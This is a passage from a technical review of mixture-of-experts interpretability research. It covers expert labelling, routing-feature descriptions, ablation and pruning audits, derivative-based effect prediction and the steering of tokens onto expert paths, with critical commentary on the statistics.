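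A high score is also limited evidence for a label, because the snippets used to write and test it all came from the expert's top 40. An average expert in OLMoE processed about 250,000 of the two million tokens. A label can fit the top snippets perfectly but describe almost none of the expert's other tokens.

### Triggers and targets

Herbst and colleagues tested whether the labels capture what experts do to the output. They took 30 experts from OLMoE and had Gemini write 20 sentences for each from its label alone. Each sentence has a trigger, where the expert should be active, and a target, a word the expert should promote. In a sentence about addressing the elephant in the room, the trigger is the "the" before "room" and the target is "room". They then estimated how much the output of each of the layer's 64 experts directly raised the target's score, and ranked the experts by that estimate.

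In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select it in 80% of cases. Both results are weaker than they look. OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so almost any selected expert that raises the target's score at all will be in the top eight. The 80% rate is also not unusual, because the router does not select an expert with an average load for 87.5% of tokens. The more useful result is that the experts ran consistently on the sentences written for them.

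This test measures attribution, although the paper presents it as causal. It divides up the target's score in a single run of an unchanged network. It leaves out the expert's effects through later layers and can't show whether other experts would have made up for its absence. Because the new sentences vary the input, the test supports claims about when an expert runs. Claims about the difference the expert makes would need an ablation, which the paper recommends as a check on labels.

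### Unrelated topics in one expert

In *RouterInterp* (October 2026), Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde try to explain why experts are selected rather than what they contribute. They note that text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must take several. Under what they call the domain specialisation hypothesis, each expert takes similar topics, so a medical expert might receive anatomy, diseases and surgery. They propose instead the superposed specialisation hypothesis, under which an expert's topics are mostly unrelated.

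One of their two arguments for it is an analogy with superposition in neurons. Anatomy and diseases often come up together, so an expert that handled both would have to keep them from interfering with each other. Anatomy and electronics rarely come up together, so they could share an expert's neurons with little interference. This is plausible, but it overlooks that related topics may need similar calculations, which would be a reason to group them.

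The other argument is that load balancing over small batches spreads each subject over many experts, because such batches often come from only a few subjects. But Lasy and colleagues note that OLMoE trained on batches of four million tokens. Balancing is therefore unlikely to explain the mixture of topics in OLMoE, unless the load-balancing penalty applied to much smaller parts of each batch.

Their evidence is the count of subjects per expert, taken from the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predict its selection. A language model described each feature, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with one domain would occupy a single group. If the features fell at random into 50 equal groups, they would occupy on average

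$$50\left(1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

of them. The actual averages were 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, each at the deepest layer tested. Experts are therefore more coherent than chance, by about a third of the distance between 16.6 and 1, but far from having a single domain.

Predicting exactly one group per expert is a strict reading of the domain hypothesis. With 50 groups, anatomy and drugs could easily fall into different ones, and a medical expert would then count as having several domains. The procedure also assigns each feature to at most one expert. If two experts shared the medical features, each would get only some of them, and the rest of its list would be weaker and perhaps less related features. The result rules out a neat division of text into one subject per expert, but the number 11 depends on these choices.

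### How *RouterInterp* writes a description

The method has three stages. The first is to find the features that get an expert selected. Let $r_i$ be the router's score for expert $i$ and $\tau_i$ the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The expert runs if its margin is positive:

$$m_i = r_i - \tau_i > 0.$$

In the layer whose four experts scored 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, with two of them running, expert B has a margin of 0.5 and expert C has one of −0.5. If a feature has strength $a_f$ and direction $d_f$, removing it would lower the margin by roughly

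$$a_f\, d_f \cdot \nabla m_i,$$

where $\nabla m_i$ is the rate at which the margin changes with the hidden state. Lasy and colleagues kept 45 features per expert, favouring those that raised the margin on tokens the expert received and not on other tokens.

Next they collected two sets of passages for each feature. The feature was active in both sets, but the router selected the expert in only one. The contrast helps show what else leads the router to select the expert. A language model (Claude Sonnet 5) then read all the passages, grouped by feature, and wrote one description of the expert. For a randomly chosen expert in gpt-oss-20b, the description covers bruises and similar injuries, code and formal notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

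The scorer, GPT-5.6 Luna, then judged 100 passages per expert, in 15 of which the expert was active.

| Prediction based on | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| A list of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| A label written by Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| A description written from passages, without features | 0.42 | – |
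| *RouterInterp* | 0.49 | 0.60 |

On gpt-oss-20b, the score is about 65% higher than that of the token list, which represents the older practice of counting usage. (The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *RouterInterp* gave 57%.) A language model that only reads passages reaches 0.42, so features account for less than half of this gain.

To check the scorer, Lasy and colleagues compared its judgments of 150 passages with those of two people. The people agreed with each other on 81% of the passages and with the scorer on 86%, so the scorer applies the descriptions about as a person would.

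### Two scales for one kind of score

It would be easy to conclude from the two papers that short labels, at 0.8 and above, work much better than *RouterInterp* descriptions at 0.49 or 0.60. The numbers aren't comparable. If a share $p$ of the passages is active, always answering "active" has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

Half of the passages in Herbst and colleagues' test were active, so marking every passage active would give an F1 of 0.67. In Lasy and colleagues' test, 15% were active, and the same strategy would give 0.26. F1 also falls for good descriptions when fewer passages are active. For example, a scorer that recognises 80% of active passages and wrongly marks 20% of inactive ones has an F1 of 0.80 when half the passages are active and 0.55 when 15% are.

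Herbst and colleagues also took active passages from each expert's peaks and let the scorer accept a rough fit, whereas Lasy and colleagues used ordinary passages and required a specific match. In the stricter test, the Herbst method fell to 0.31 on OLMoE, barely above the empty strategy. Lasy and colleagues report that 19% of its descriptions scored zero because they were too narrow. A label of at most 12 words, written from an expert's peaks, was unlikely to cover everything the router sends to that expert, so the low score doesn't show that the label is wrong about the peaks.

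Even the ranking of methods can depend on the mix of passages. On gpt-oss-20b, descriptions written without features were broad, with an average recall of 0.81 and precision of 0.30, against 0.64 and 0.47 for *RouterInterp*. Broad descriptions do better when active passages are common, because there are fewer inactive ones to mark by mistake. A rough conversion of these averages to a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages suggests scores of about 0.76 for the broad descriptions and 0.72 for *RouterInterp*, which would reverse their ranking.

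The two papers' conclusions conflict less than their titles suggest, because an expert could do one narrow job, such as closing brackets, where it contributes most and still receive tokens from a dozen unrelated topics the rest of the time.

### What experts add to the output

A study from November 2026 looked at experts from the output side. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. A layer's output is a weighted sum of expert outputs, and the autoencoder computes the strength of each active feature by a linear rule. The strength $a_f$ therefore divides exactly among the experts that ran:

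$$a_f = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,\bigl(v_f \cdot E_i(h)\bigr) + b_f,$$

where $v_f$ and $b_f$ are the autoencoder's parameters for that feature. Each term is one expert's push on the feature, and its share of all the positive pushes is its contribution share. Unlike an expert's contribution to the layer as a whole, this measure takes account of direction.

Zhuo and colleagues sorted each token's gate weights, and each active feature's contribution shares, from largest to smallest. The averages at layer 30 were as follows.

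| Rank among the eight experts | Gate weight | Contribution share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.169 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.115 |
| 8 | 0.074 | 0.005 |

One of the eight experts typically supplies half of a feature, but someone who read only the gate weights would think that all eight contributed fairly evenly.

Sorting alone produces some of this concentration. If eight experts had equal gate weights and random pushes (drawn from an exponential distribution), the largest share would still average 0.34. The stronger evidence is that the same experts repeatedly have the largest shares. When shares were averaged over 1.5 billion tokens, between 57% and 62% of the features in each layer had exactly one expert with a share of at least 20%. If 128 experts were equally important, each would have a share of less than 1%.

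A language model then described the features that each expert drives. At layer 30, 87% of the sampled features from expert 50 concerned Java programming, compared with 2% of features from other experts. For expert 57, 79% concerned front-end web development, compared with 3.5% for other experts. The labels of all 128 experts fell into eleven domains, and computing was the largest, with 28 experts. Text form, which covers punctuation, document structure and garbled characters, had 21 experts and would not appear in a chart of expert use by subject.

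Expert 72 has two themes, algorithms and physical fitness, much as the superposed specialisation hypothesis predicts. For most experts, though, Zhuo and colleagues find that the features concentrate on a few themes, a clearer specialisation than *RouterInterp* reports. The two studies use different models, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has two to four times as many experts per layer to divide the topics among. They also measure different things, since the features that cause a router to select an expert need not resemble the features that the expert then produces.

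The percentages also count features rather than tokens. An autoencoder can split one concept into many features, as Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge. If it split Java into hundreds of features and cooking into five, an expert that handled both would appear to specialise almost entirely in Java.

### Was superposition a misdiagnosis?

Lasy and colleagues draw the main argument for their hypothesis from superposition in neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of that evidence, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

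The best-known case is a neuron in an early image classifier that responded to cats and to cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape that both have in common, though it had seemed to combine two unrelated concepts. Cammarata also retrained the classifier using later improvements in network design and found nearly all the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated ones.

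Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron comes to detect patterns related to those it already detects as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined unrelated things.

If this is right, some of the apparently unrelated topics in an expert may have an undiscovered connection. The cluster count could not reveal it, because descriptions of cats and cars would fall into different groups even if a V shape linked them. The connection might also lie in the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and promotes "John"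 in both cases. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by what they mean or by the processing they need.

If Cammarata's claim is right, the interference argument would lose much of its support, since it assumes that networks group unrelated things because they rarely occur together. The measured variety of topics within an expert would remain, because the claim is about neurons, and an expert in gpt-oss-20b has 2,880 of them. Even if every neuron had a single job, an expert could handle bruises with some neurons and diodes with others. Tracking an expert's topics during training would help show whether new topics are offshoots of existing ones or are packed in arbitrarily. Offshoots should appear near topics the expert already handles, while arbitrary packing would have no such pattern.

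The essay also reports that dense models and mixtures of experts look about equally clean, which seems at odds with the advantage that Herbst and colleagues found for experts. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the expert neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could also distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

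Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. inneratom-ai points out that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. Counting it raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%. In one family of dense models, the number of neurons needed per token rose with model size, from 14,000 to 286,000. A prediction that depended on that many neurons would not be readable even if each neuron were.

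### Predicting without explaining

*RouterInterp* can use only what its sparse autoencoders capture. They take as input the hidden state before each layer's attention step, while the router receives it afterwards, so the features miss whatever that step adds. The autoencoders also reconstruct some layers better than others. Lasy and colleagues tested how well the features predict routing without verbal descriptions. The last two columns of the table come from different tests, so values should be compared between layers, not between the two columns.

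| Layer of gpt-oss-20b | Variation the autoencoder misses | F1 from features | F1 from descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7% | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 7.7% | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 13.7% | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 19.1% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 11.7% | 0.79 | 0.45 |

Layer 16 has the worst reconstruction and, as expected, the worst predictions of routing from features. Yet its descriptions are among the best, while those for layer 20, where features predict routing most accurately, are the worst. The relationship was weaker with a second set of autoencoders, but still not positive. Lasy and colleagues suggest that the language models that write and score the descriptions may hide the effect of reconstruction quality. Alternatively, the descriptions may succeed partly by naming recognisable kinds of text that accompany the features driving the router, rather than the features themselves.

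A description can predict well and still give the wrong reason for an expert's behaviour. Herbst and colleagues labelled one expert in OLMoE as handling names and places from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African ones, and the label scored 0.88. On closer inspection, they found that the expert responds to letter sequences such as "iy" and "awa" and promotes similar fragments. One of its top passages is about the website GuruFocus.com. The label scores well because such sequences are common in names transliterated into English, but it could badly mislead someone checking how the model treats people from different cultures.

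Lasy and colleagues write that their descriptions capture why tokens reach an expert as well as which tokens do. Predicting routes in ordinary text can't establish this, because the real reason for a route occurs there together with the features that usually accompany it. A stronger test would separate them, for instance by putting an invented English-sounding name containing "awa" into a passage about Ohio, then replacing it with an Asian name without such fragments. The router's choices would show whether routing to the expert depends on the letters or the culture.

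## Removing experts to test whether gate weights show importance

Diagrams often show experts with large gate weights as bigger or darker, suggesting that the model depends on them more. Researchers disputed a very similar interpretation of attention weights in 2019.

Many text classifiers of that time computed a hidden state for each word, gave each state an attention weight, and based their decision on the weighted sum. The weights added up to one, like gate weights, and people often highlighted the words with the largest weights as the reason for the decision. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this by leaving out one word at a time. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's weight and the effect of omitting it was only about 0.3, and on posts about hockey and baseball it was 0.14 or less. They could also change the weights drastically without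 changing the decision. One classifier gave the word "waste" a large weight in a negative review, but it reached the same decision when they moved the weight to "was".

This is less surprising because the hidden state for "was" already contained information about the words around it. The weights agreed much better with a gradient-based measure of importance in simpler classifiers that processed each word separately. The correlations were 0.65 to 0.81 in those classifiers, compared with 0.08 to 0.47 in the ones that mixed in context.

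Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set those weights by hand for each text, so a trained classifier might never compute them itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained classifiers with all the weights equal. On the hockey and baseball posts, these did almost as well (an F1 of 0.934 instead of 0.942), so that task can't show whether attention weights explain anything. The same check is useful for experts, because if a layer does equally well whichever experts it runs, no ranking of the experts can predict much.

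### Sixty tests of usage statistics

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, carried out a comparable test on experts. Their target was pruning, in which engineers permanently remove experts to save memory and often use statistics about past use to decide which ones to remove. They examined four such statistics:

- how often the expert runs;
- its activation norm, meaning how large its activations are;
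- its average gate weight when it runs;
- how much its activations vary.

They calculated these four statistics on Wikipedia text for OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and tested five layers of each model. This gave 60 cells, each a combination of model, layer and statistic. For each cell they sampled 200 token positions. At each position they ranked the experts that had run by the statistic, set the output of the highest-ranked expert to zero, and measured the change in the model's loss. They then restored that expert and did the same with the lowest-ranked one.

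The loss at token $t$ is $L_t = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. If $L_t^{(-i)}$ is the loss without expert $i$, the expert's importance for that token is

$$\Delta L_i^{(t)} = L_t^{(-i)} - L_t.$$

If removing an expert lowers the probability of the right word from 50% to 40%, its importance is 0.22. If a statistic is useful, the expert it ranks highest should have higher importance than the one it ranks lowest. Engmann and colleagues report this difference in importance as Cohen's $d$, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across tokens. If the differences follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.23 would mean that the top-ranked expert mattered more for about 59% of tokens, compared with 50% for a useless statistic.

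Twenty tests per model would produce some false positives by chance, so they required a p-value below 0.0025 instead of the usual 0.05. They also required the result to hold under a Wilcoxon test, which is less sensitive to a few extreme tokens. None of the 60 tests met both requirements. As a control, they ranked the experts by their gate weights on the very token being tested. This ranking passed in one of 15 layers, the last layer of OLMoE, with a $d$ of 0.23.

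Averaging their results over the 15 layers gives a somewhat different picture from the pass-or-fail count.

| Experts ranked by | Layers with positive $d$ (of 15) | Average $d$ | Highest $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often they run | 10 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Activation norm | 14 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Average gate weight when running | 8 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Variation in activations | 12 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Gate weight on the token itself | 13 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

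Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent, as they would be if there were no effect. That description fits the average gate weight, but activation norm has the expected sign in 14 of 15 layers. If the layers were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times. The effect is probably real but tiny. With an average $d$ of 0.06, choosing by activation norm would identify the more important expert for roughly 53% of tokens. Choosing by the gate weight on the token itself is hardly more accurate.

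The one success for gate weights is also similar to a result that Engmann and colleagues dismiss as noise. At the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, variation in activations reached a $d$ of 0.22, with p-values of 0.002 on the main test and 0.036 on the Wilcoxon test. The gate-weight result, which they accept, had p-values of 0.0013 and 0.019. Both results would pass with a Wilcoxon limit of 0.05 and fail with the corrected limits. This matters because they use the gate-weight result to argue that their test was sensitive enough to find an effect.

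With 200 positions per cell, each estimate of $d$ is uncertain by about ±0.14. A true effect of 0.15 would have met the main threshold less than one time in five. Engmann and colleagues therefore claim only that no statistic gave a reliably positive effect, not that the effects are zero.

Clearer patterns appear when researchers average over many tokens. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) replaced selected experts in three layers each of OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE. In seven of the nine layers, replacing the expert with the highest router score did more damage than replacing all the other selected experts together (only one other in Mixtral). Both exceptions were in OLMoE. Lower-ranked experts still helped, but by less and less. At OLMoE's last layer, adding the second expert reduced the loss by 0.091 and adding the eighth by 0.003. So a router's ranking reflects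 importance to some extent on average, but importance varies so much between tokens that the ranking is a poor guide to any one of them.

### Seven of eight experts removed

Engmann and colleagues also removed several of OLMoE's eight active experts at once. Working on one layer at a time, they zeroed the one to seven experts with the largest gate weights at 500 token positions. In the five layers they tested up to layer 9, removing seven experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083. An increase of 0.083 is a relative drop of about 8% in the typical probability of the right next token. The last layer was much more sensitive, with average loss rising by 0.155 after two removals and 0.431 after seven.

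If removing nearly any set of experts from a layer does little harm, almost any pruning rule will look good, whether it picks experts by usage or at random. Low damage after pruning is therefore evidence that a rule identified the unimportant experts only if random removal does clearly more harm.

Some tokens were affected far more than the averages suggest. At layer 9, one token in twenty lost at least 0.709, so the probability of the right word at least halved. At the last layer, one in twenty lost at least 2.633, which cut the probability to a fourteenth or less, although the median token was almost unaffected. Single experts can matter greatly for particular words in other networks too. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), zeroing one expert cut the probability of "brain" in a medical sentence from 15.6% to 3.9%.

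It is also unclear whether the remaining expert does the work of all eight or the whole layer adds little to the prediction of most next words. The second is possible because removing seven experts leaves intact everything that earlier layers added to the hidden state. Removing the eighth expert as well would help to distinguish these possibilities. The experiment also covers only one model, and damage could accumulate if engineers removed experts from every layer at once.

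*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) reports a similar lack of effect for experts associated with concepts such as religion or clock times. Removing one such expert from one layer didn't reliably reduce the probability of the concept's words more than removing a matched control expert did. The test could hardly have shown a drop for clock times in a single run, because the model already gave those words a probability of 99.98%. The model may also compensate when one expert is missing.

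People who work on pruning have a more favourable view of usage statistics. According to *FN-Prune* (2026), how often an expert runs predicts the damage from removing it well enough for quality to decline smoothly under moderate pruning. This can be true even if the audit is right, because the total damage depends on how many tokens an expert processes:

$$\text{average damage per token of text} = u_i \times \overline{\Delta L_i},$$

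where $u_i$ is the share of tokens on which expert $i$ runs and $\overline{\Delta L_i}$ is its average importance on those tokens. Suppose expert A runs on 20% of tokens and expert B on 2%, and removing either raises the loss by 0.01 whenever it runs. Removing A does ten times as much damage overall, so a rule based on frequency rightly removes B. Yet on a token where both run, they are equally important, and the audit would find that frequency predicts nothing.

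Engmann and colleagues attribute the success of existing pruning methods to redundancy rather than to good selection. Their test can't establish this, because it compares only experts that run on the same token, which removes the main advantage of counting usage. The test also removed a single expert at a single position, whereas pruning removes experts for every token at once, and engineers often retrain the model afterwards. The test is still good evidence against a claim that matters more for explanations, that a heavily used or heavily weighted expert must have been important for a given word.

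### When later routers choose differently

*Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) points out that most pruning rules score each expert by itself and ignore how experts interact. For example, switching a single expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B changed which experts later routers selected.

*TENP* (2026) reports that after a DeepSeek model was pruned, some of the remaining experts ran much more often, others ran less often, and a few stopped running entirely. The changes were larger in deeper layers. If the hidden states had stayed the same, removing experts from a layer could only have freed places for the others, so the declines must come from changed hidden states. Usage statistics collected before pruning may therefore describe the pruned model poorly.

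Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these later choices matter in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*. They gave multiple-choice questions to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, and swapped selected experts for unselected ones at the last token of the prompt. Each intervention changed one expert in one, two or three chosen layers. They then measured how much each intervention changed the gap between the model's scores for the reference answer and the strongest competing answer.

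Running the model again for every possible swap is slow, so researchers often predict the effects from derivatives instead. Let $f(t)$ be the score gap when a fraction $t$ of the original expert's output has been replaced by the new expert's output. Derivatives describe how $f$ changes as $t$ rises from 0 to 1, but if a later router switches experts somewhere along the way, $f$ can jump. If the switches occur at $\tau_1, \tau_2, \ldots$, the full effect is

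$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_j \bigl[f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-)\bigr].$$

The integral covers the smooth changes and the sum covers the jumps. Suppose the score gap rises smoothly by 0.2 but falls by 0.3 when a later router switches from expert C to expert D. The true effect is −0.1, but a method based on derivatives would predict 0.2 no matter how many points along the path it sampled.

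To see how often this matters, Xu and colleagues ran 32 combinations of swaps on each of 24 questions, once where the later routers could select different experts and once where the later layers kept their original experts, though their gate weights could still change.

| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of effect, later experts free | 0.108 | 0.401 |
| Average size of effect, later experts fixed | 0.098 | 0.372 |
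| Average difference between the two effects of the same swap | 0.058 | 0.123 |
| Error of the derivative method, later experts free | 0.0553 | 0.1215 |
| Error of the derivative method, later experts fixed | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

The derivative method was almost perfect when the later experts were fixed. But when later routers could choose experts freely, its error in Qwen3.6 was about half the size of a typical effect, and sampling 20 points along the path instead of 5 hardly reduced it. Later routers changed their selections in 92% of the combinations for Qwen3.6 and 84% for Gemma4, usually in two or three layers.

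Xu and colleagues emphasise that fixing the later experts preserves over 90% of the average effect size. The later choices still matter, because fixing them changed the effect of each swap by 0.058 on average in Qwen3.6 (third row of the table), more than half the size of a typical effect. Some effects grew and others shrank, so the average size stayed about the same.

Their own prediction method adds an estimate of what the later routers will do. From one ordinary run, they record the router scores and the outputs of the experts, including experts that the router did not select. With these they build a rough model of the network's response and use it twice, once with later choices free and once with them fixed. The difference, $S_{\text{free}} - S_{\text{fixed}}$, is added to the derivative estimate:

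$$\text{predicted effect} = f'(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(0) + S_{\text{free}} - S_{\text{fixed}}.$$

Compared with the derivative method, this reduced the error by 60% to 63% for Qwen3.6 and by 22% to 47% for Gemma4 on 158 questions from three benchmarks. It also identified 79% of the five most influential combinations among the 32 in Qwen3.6, up from 63%. The rise in Gemma4, from 78% to 83%, was about as large as its standard error.

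Adding up the measured effects of single swaps identified only 69% of the top five in Qwen3.6 and 77% in Gemma4. Knowing exactly what each expert does alone is therefore not enough to predict the effect of changing several together, which is a problem for pruning rules that score experts one by one.

The method doesn't yet save time. For Qwen3.6, predicting the effects of 32 combinations took about 112 seconds, while running them took 2.3. The main results also use high-precision arithmetic. In earlier measurements with the more common 16-bit numbers, the error fell by only 6% for Qwen3.6 and 14% for Gemma4. All the swaps were in three fairly late layers, which left at most ten other layers where the routing could change, so swaps in early layers might have more complicated effects.

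Attributing a model's output to the words of a prompt runs into the same difficulty. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to OLMoE. This method moves in small steps from a blank input to the real one and divides the total change in the output among the words, so the shares should add up to that total. With 200 steps, the median discrepancy was 47% when the model chose experts afresh at each step and 17% when Nguyen kept the experts it had selected for the real input. The word rankings were still useful when experts were chosen afresh, since deleting the highest-ranked words had more effect than deleting random ones in 91% of cases.

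Attribution with the experts fixed measures how a word affected the answer given that those experts ran, but it leaves out any influence the word had by causing them to be selected. If "horse" affects an answer mainly by sending a token to expert B, this method could attribute very little of the answer to "horse". Someone who wants to know what would happen if the word or the expert were removed needs the version in which the routers can change their selections, even though it is harder to compute.

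### Routing among whole models

Some systems route between complete language models instead of experts inside one model. In *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*, Ghosh, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied a trained controller, or orchestrator, that passes a question along a chain of models chosen from a pool of ten. They measured how heavily the orchestrator used each model by the probability that other models in the chain would hand over to that model. They measured each model's importance by how strongly small changes in the representation of its output would affect the orchestrator's choices.

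How heavily a model was used was an unreliable guide to its importance. Over five rounds of training on each of three benchmarks, the rank correlation between use and importance ranged from 0.15 to 0.65 and was statistically significant only once. But all 15 correlations were positive, and with ten models a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant, so a moderate relationship is quite possible. Three of the ten were the same Llama model with the same, nearly deterministic settings. The orchestrator could use one copy heavily even though the other two could replace it, and any ranking among the three would be fairly arbitrary.

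Ghosh and colleagues then removed either the most important model or the most used one and measured how far the handover probabilities shifted.

| Benchmark | Shift after removing the most important model | Shift after removing the most used model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.38 | 0.11 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.37 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The gap is large for mathematics, inconclusive for general knowledge, and reversed for programming. So heavy use didn't imply importance, and the gradient measure didn't consistently identify the model whose removal was most disruptive.

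Both comparisons concern the orchestrator's choices, which a model can influence without improving the answers. Removing the most important model lowered accuracy by 2.3 points in mathematics, 3.4 in programming and 5.8 in general knowledge. Testing whether usage is a worse guide to answer quality would require the same accuracy figures for removing the most used model and for removing a random one.

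## Forcing and retraining routes to see what they control

Removing an expert shows what a model loses without it. Researchers can also force a token onto experts that the router would not have chosen. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma forced tokens along whole paths to test whether the paths that Ye and colleagues call monosemantic have a matching effect on what a model writes.

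### Steering tokens onto a path

They take the target path from the model itself. To build one for religion, they run words such as "prayer", "scripture" and "faith" through Qwen3-30B-A3B and record the highest-scoring expert for each word in each layer. The target in a layer is the expert that comes top for the most words. While the model generates text, they add a constant $s$ to the target's score in every steered layer:

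$$\tilde r_i = \begin{cases} r_i + s & \text{if expert } i \text{ is the target} \\ r_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $s = 8$, their usual setting, the target takes one of the eight places and the router fills the other seven. Any large change in routing could disturb the text, so as a control they apply the same bias to one randomly chosen expert per layer. This random path shows how much of an effect comes from disturbance alone.

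Athmaram and colleagues first tested the colons whose paths Ye and colleagues had drawn. They steered colons before a type in Python code onto the path for colons in clock times, and the share of digits in the output rose from 0.09 to 0.79. With the random path, the share was 0.02. On the clock-time path, the model wrote strings such as 188108824081 instead of completions such as "int = 0".

The paper describes this as a 44-fold increase over the random path. The increase over the unsteered model is smaller, about ninefold, because the random path suppressed digits. The strings are also not times, so the path seems to control whether digits follow more than whether a time follows.

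For topics, they built a path from Chinese religious words and steered 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", onto it. English religious words became 7.1 times as likely as under the random path, and words on a second list 12.4 times as likely. Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the model can't have been repeating the words that defined the path. But the generated text hardly changed.

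Athmaram and colleagues explain the difference by self-reinforcement. Once the model has written a digit, that digit becomes part of the context and makes another digit more likely. They tested this by steering only part of a 12-token continuation:

| Tokens steered | Share of digits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09 |
| The first only | 0.21 |
| The first four | 0.60 |
| All after the fourth | 0.41 |
| All | 0.79 |

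Brief steering is evidently enough to start a run of digits. Religious words may not reinforce themselves, but that is only a hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that they seldom appear in the first place. Steering raised their total probability from 0.12% to 0.83% per token, so a 20-token continuation would contain one only about 15% of the time. In a similar test with colons, clock-time tokens reached a probability of 46%. Adding one religious word to the unsteered text and checking whether more follow could separate the two explanations.

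The topic paths also differ in how well they match their names. Of the paths for nine concepts, only those for religion and money steered strongly. Promoting the nature path made nature words less likely than under the random path and multiplied the odds of religious words by about five. Religious words may be easy to promote through several paths, although the religion path promoted them most.

### How strong the push is

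A bias of 8 multiplies the exponential of a score by about 3,000. An expert that would have had a gate weight of 0.008 among the selected eight ends up with 0.96, which is about what the steered targets received. By comparison, an expert that naturally ranks first has a weight of about 0.42. Steering therefore nearly removes the other seven experts as well as adding the target, since those seven share only about 4% of the weight.

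With a bias of 6, the target already ranked first in every steered layer, but the extra weight from raising the bias to 8 still increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.14 to 0.46.

Athmaram and colleagues tested whether the choice of expert matters apart from its weight by forcing either the religion expert or a random one into the selected set at a range of weights. At a weight of 0.42, the religion experts made religious words 3.45 times as likely as in the unsteered model, while random experts did not make them more likely at any weight. The effect disappeared at 0.125, the weight each expert would get if eight shared it equally. They conclude that the direction of the effect depends on which expert is used and its size on the expert's weight.

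This check is less natural than it sounds. The researchers set the weight before the model rescaled all eight weights to sum to one, so the nominal 0.42 became about 0.55. The 2.9-fold increase on the second word list was not statistically significant. The experiment still gives the religion expert a large weight in many layers at once on text unrelated to religion. Xu and colleagues point out that replacing an expert can change which experts later, unsteered layers select, and the measured effect includes any such changes.

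Religion steering gave very different results in other models.

| Model | Concepts with their own path (of 6) | Religious words, relative to the random path |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 | 7.1× |
| OLMoE | 6 | 1.3× |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5 | 0.2× |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 3.2× |

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the religion path made religious words a fifth as likely as the random path did. The paper suggests that shared experts leave no single expert whose promotion would bring out a concept, but Qwen1.5-MoE has a shared expert too. The model with the fewest distinct paths steered second best, so the table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that steering depends on whether a concept has its own path.

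In OLMoE, the effect of steering depended heavily on the total of the selected routing weights. The model doesn't rescale these weights to sum to one, so the bias raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98, more than doubling the weight on the experts' combined output. Steering the colon then had no effect. When Athmaram and colleagues held the total at its usual value, the share of digits rose from 0.04 to 0.28. With the same correction, religious words were more likely than with the random path but slightly less likely than with no steering. The ratio to the random path can therefore exceed 1 even when steering hasn't made the words more likely.

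### "Planning" experts that do not control planning

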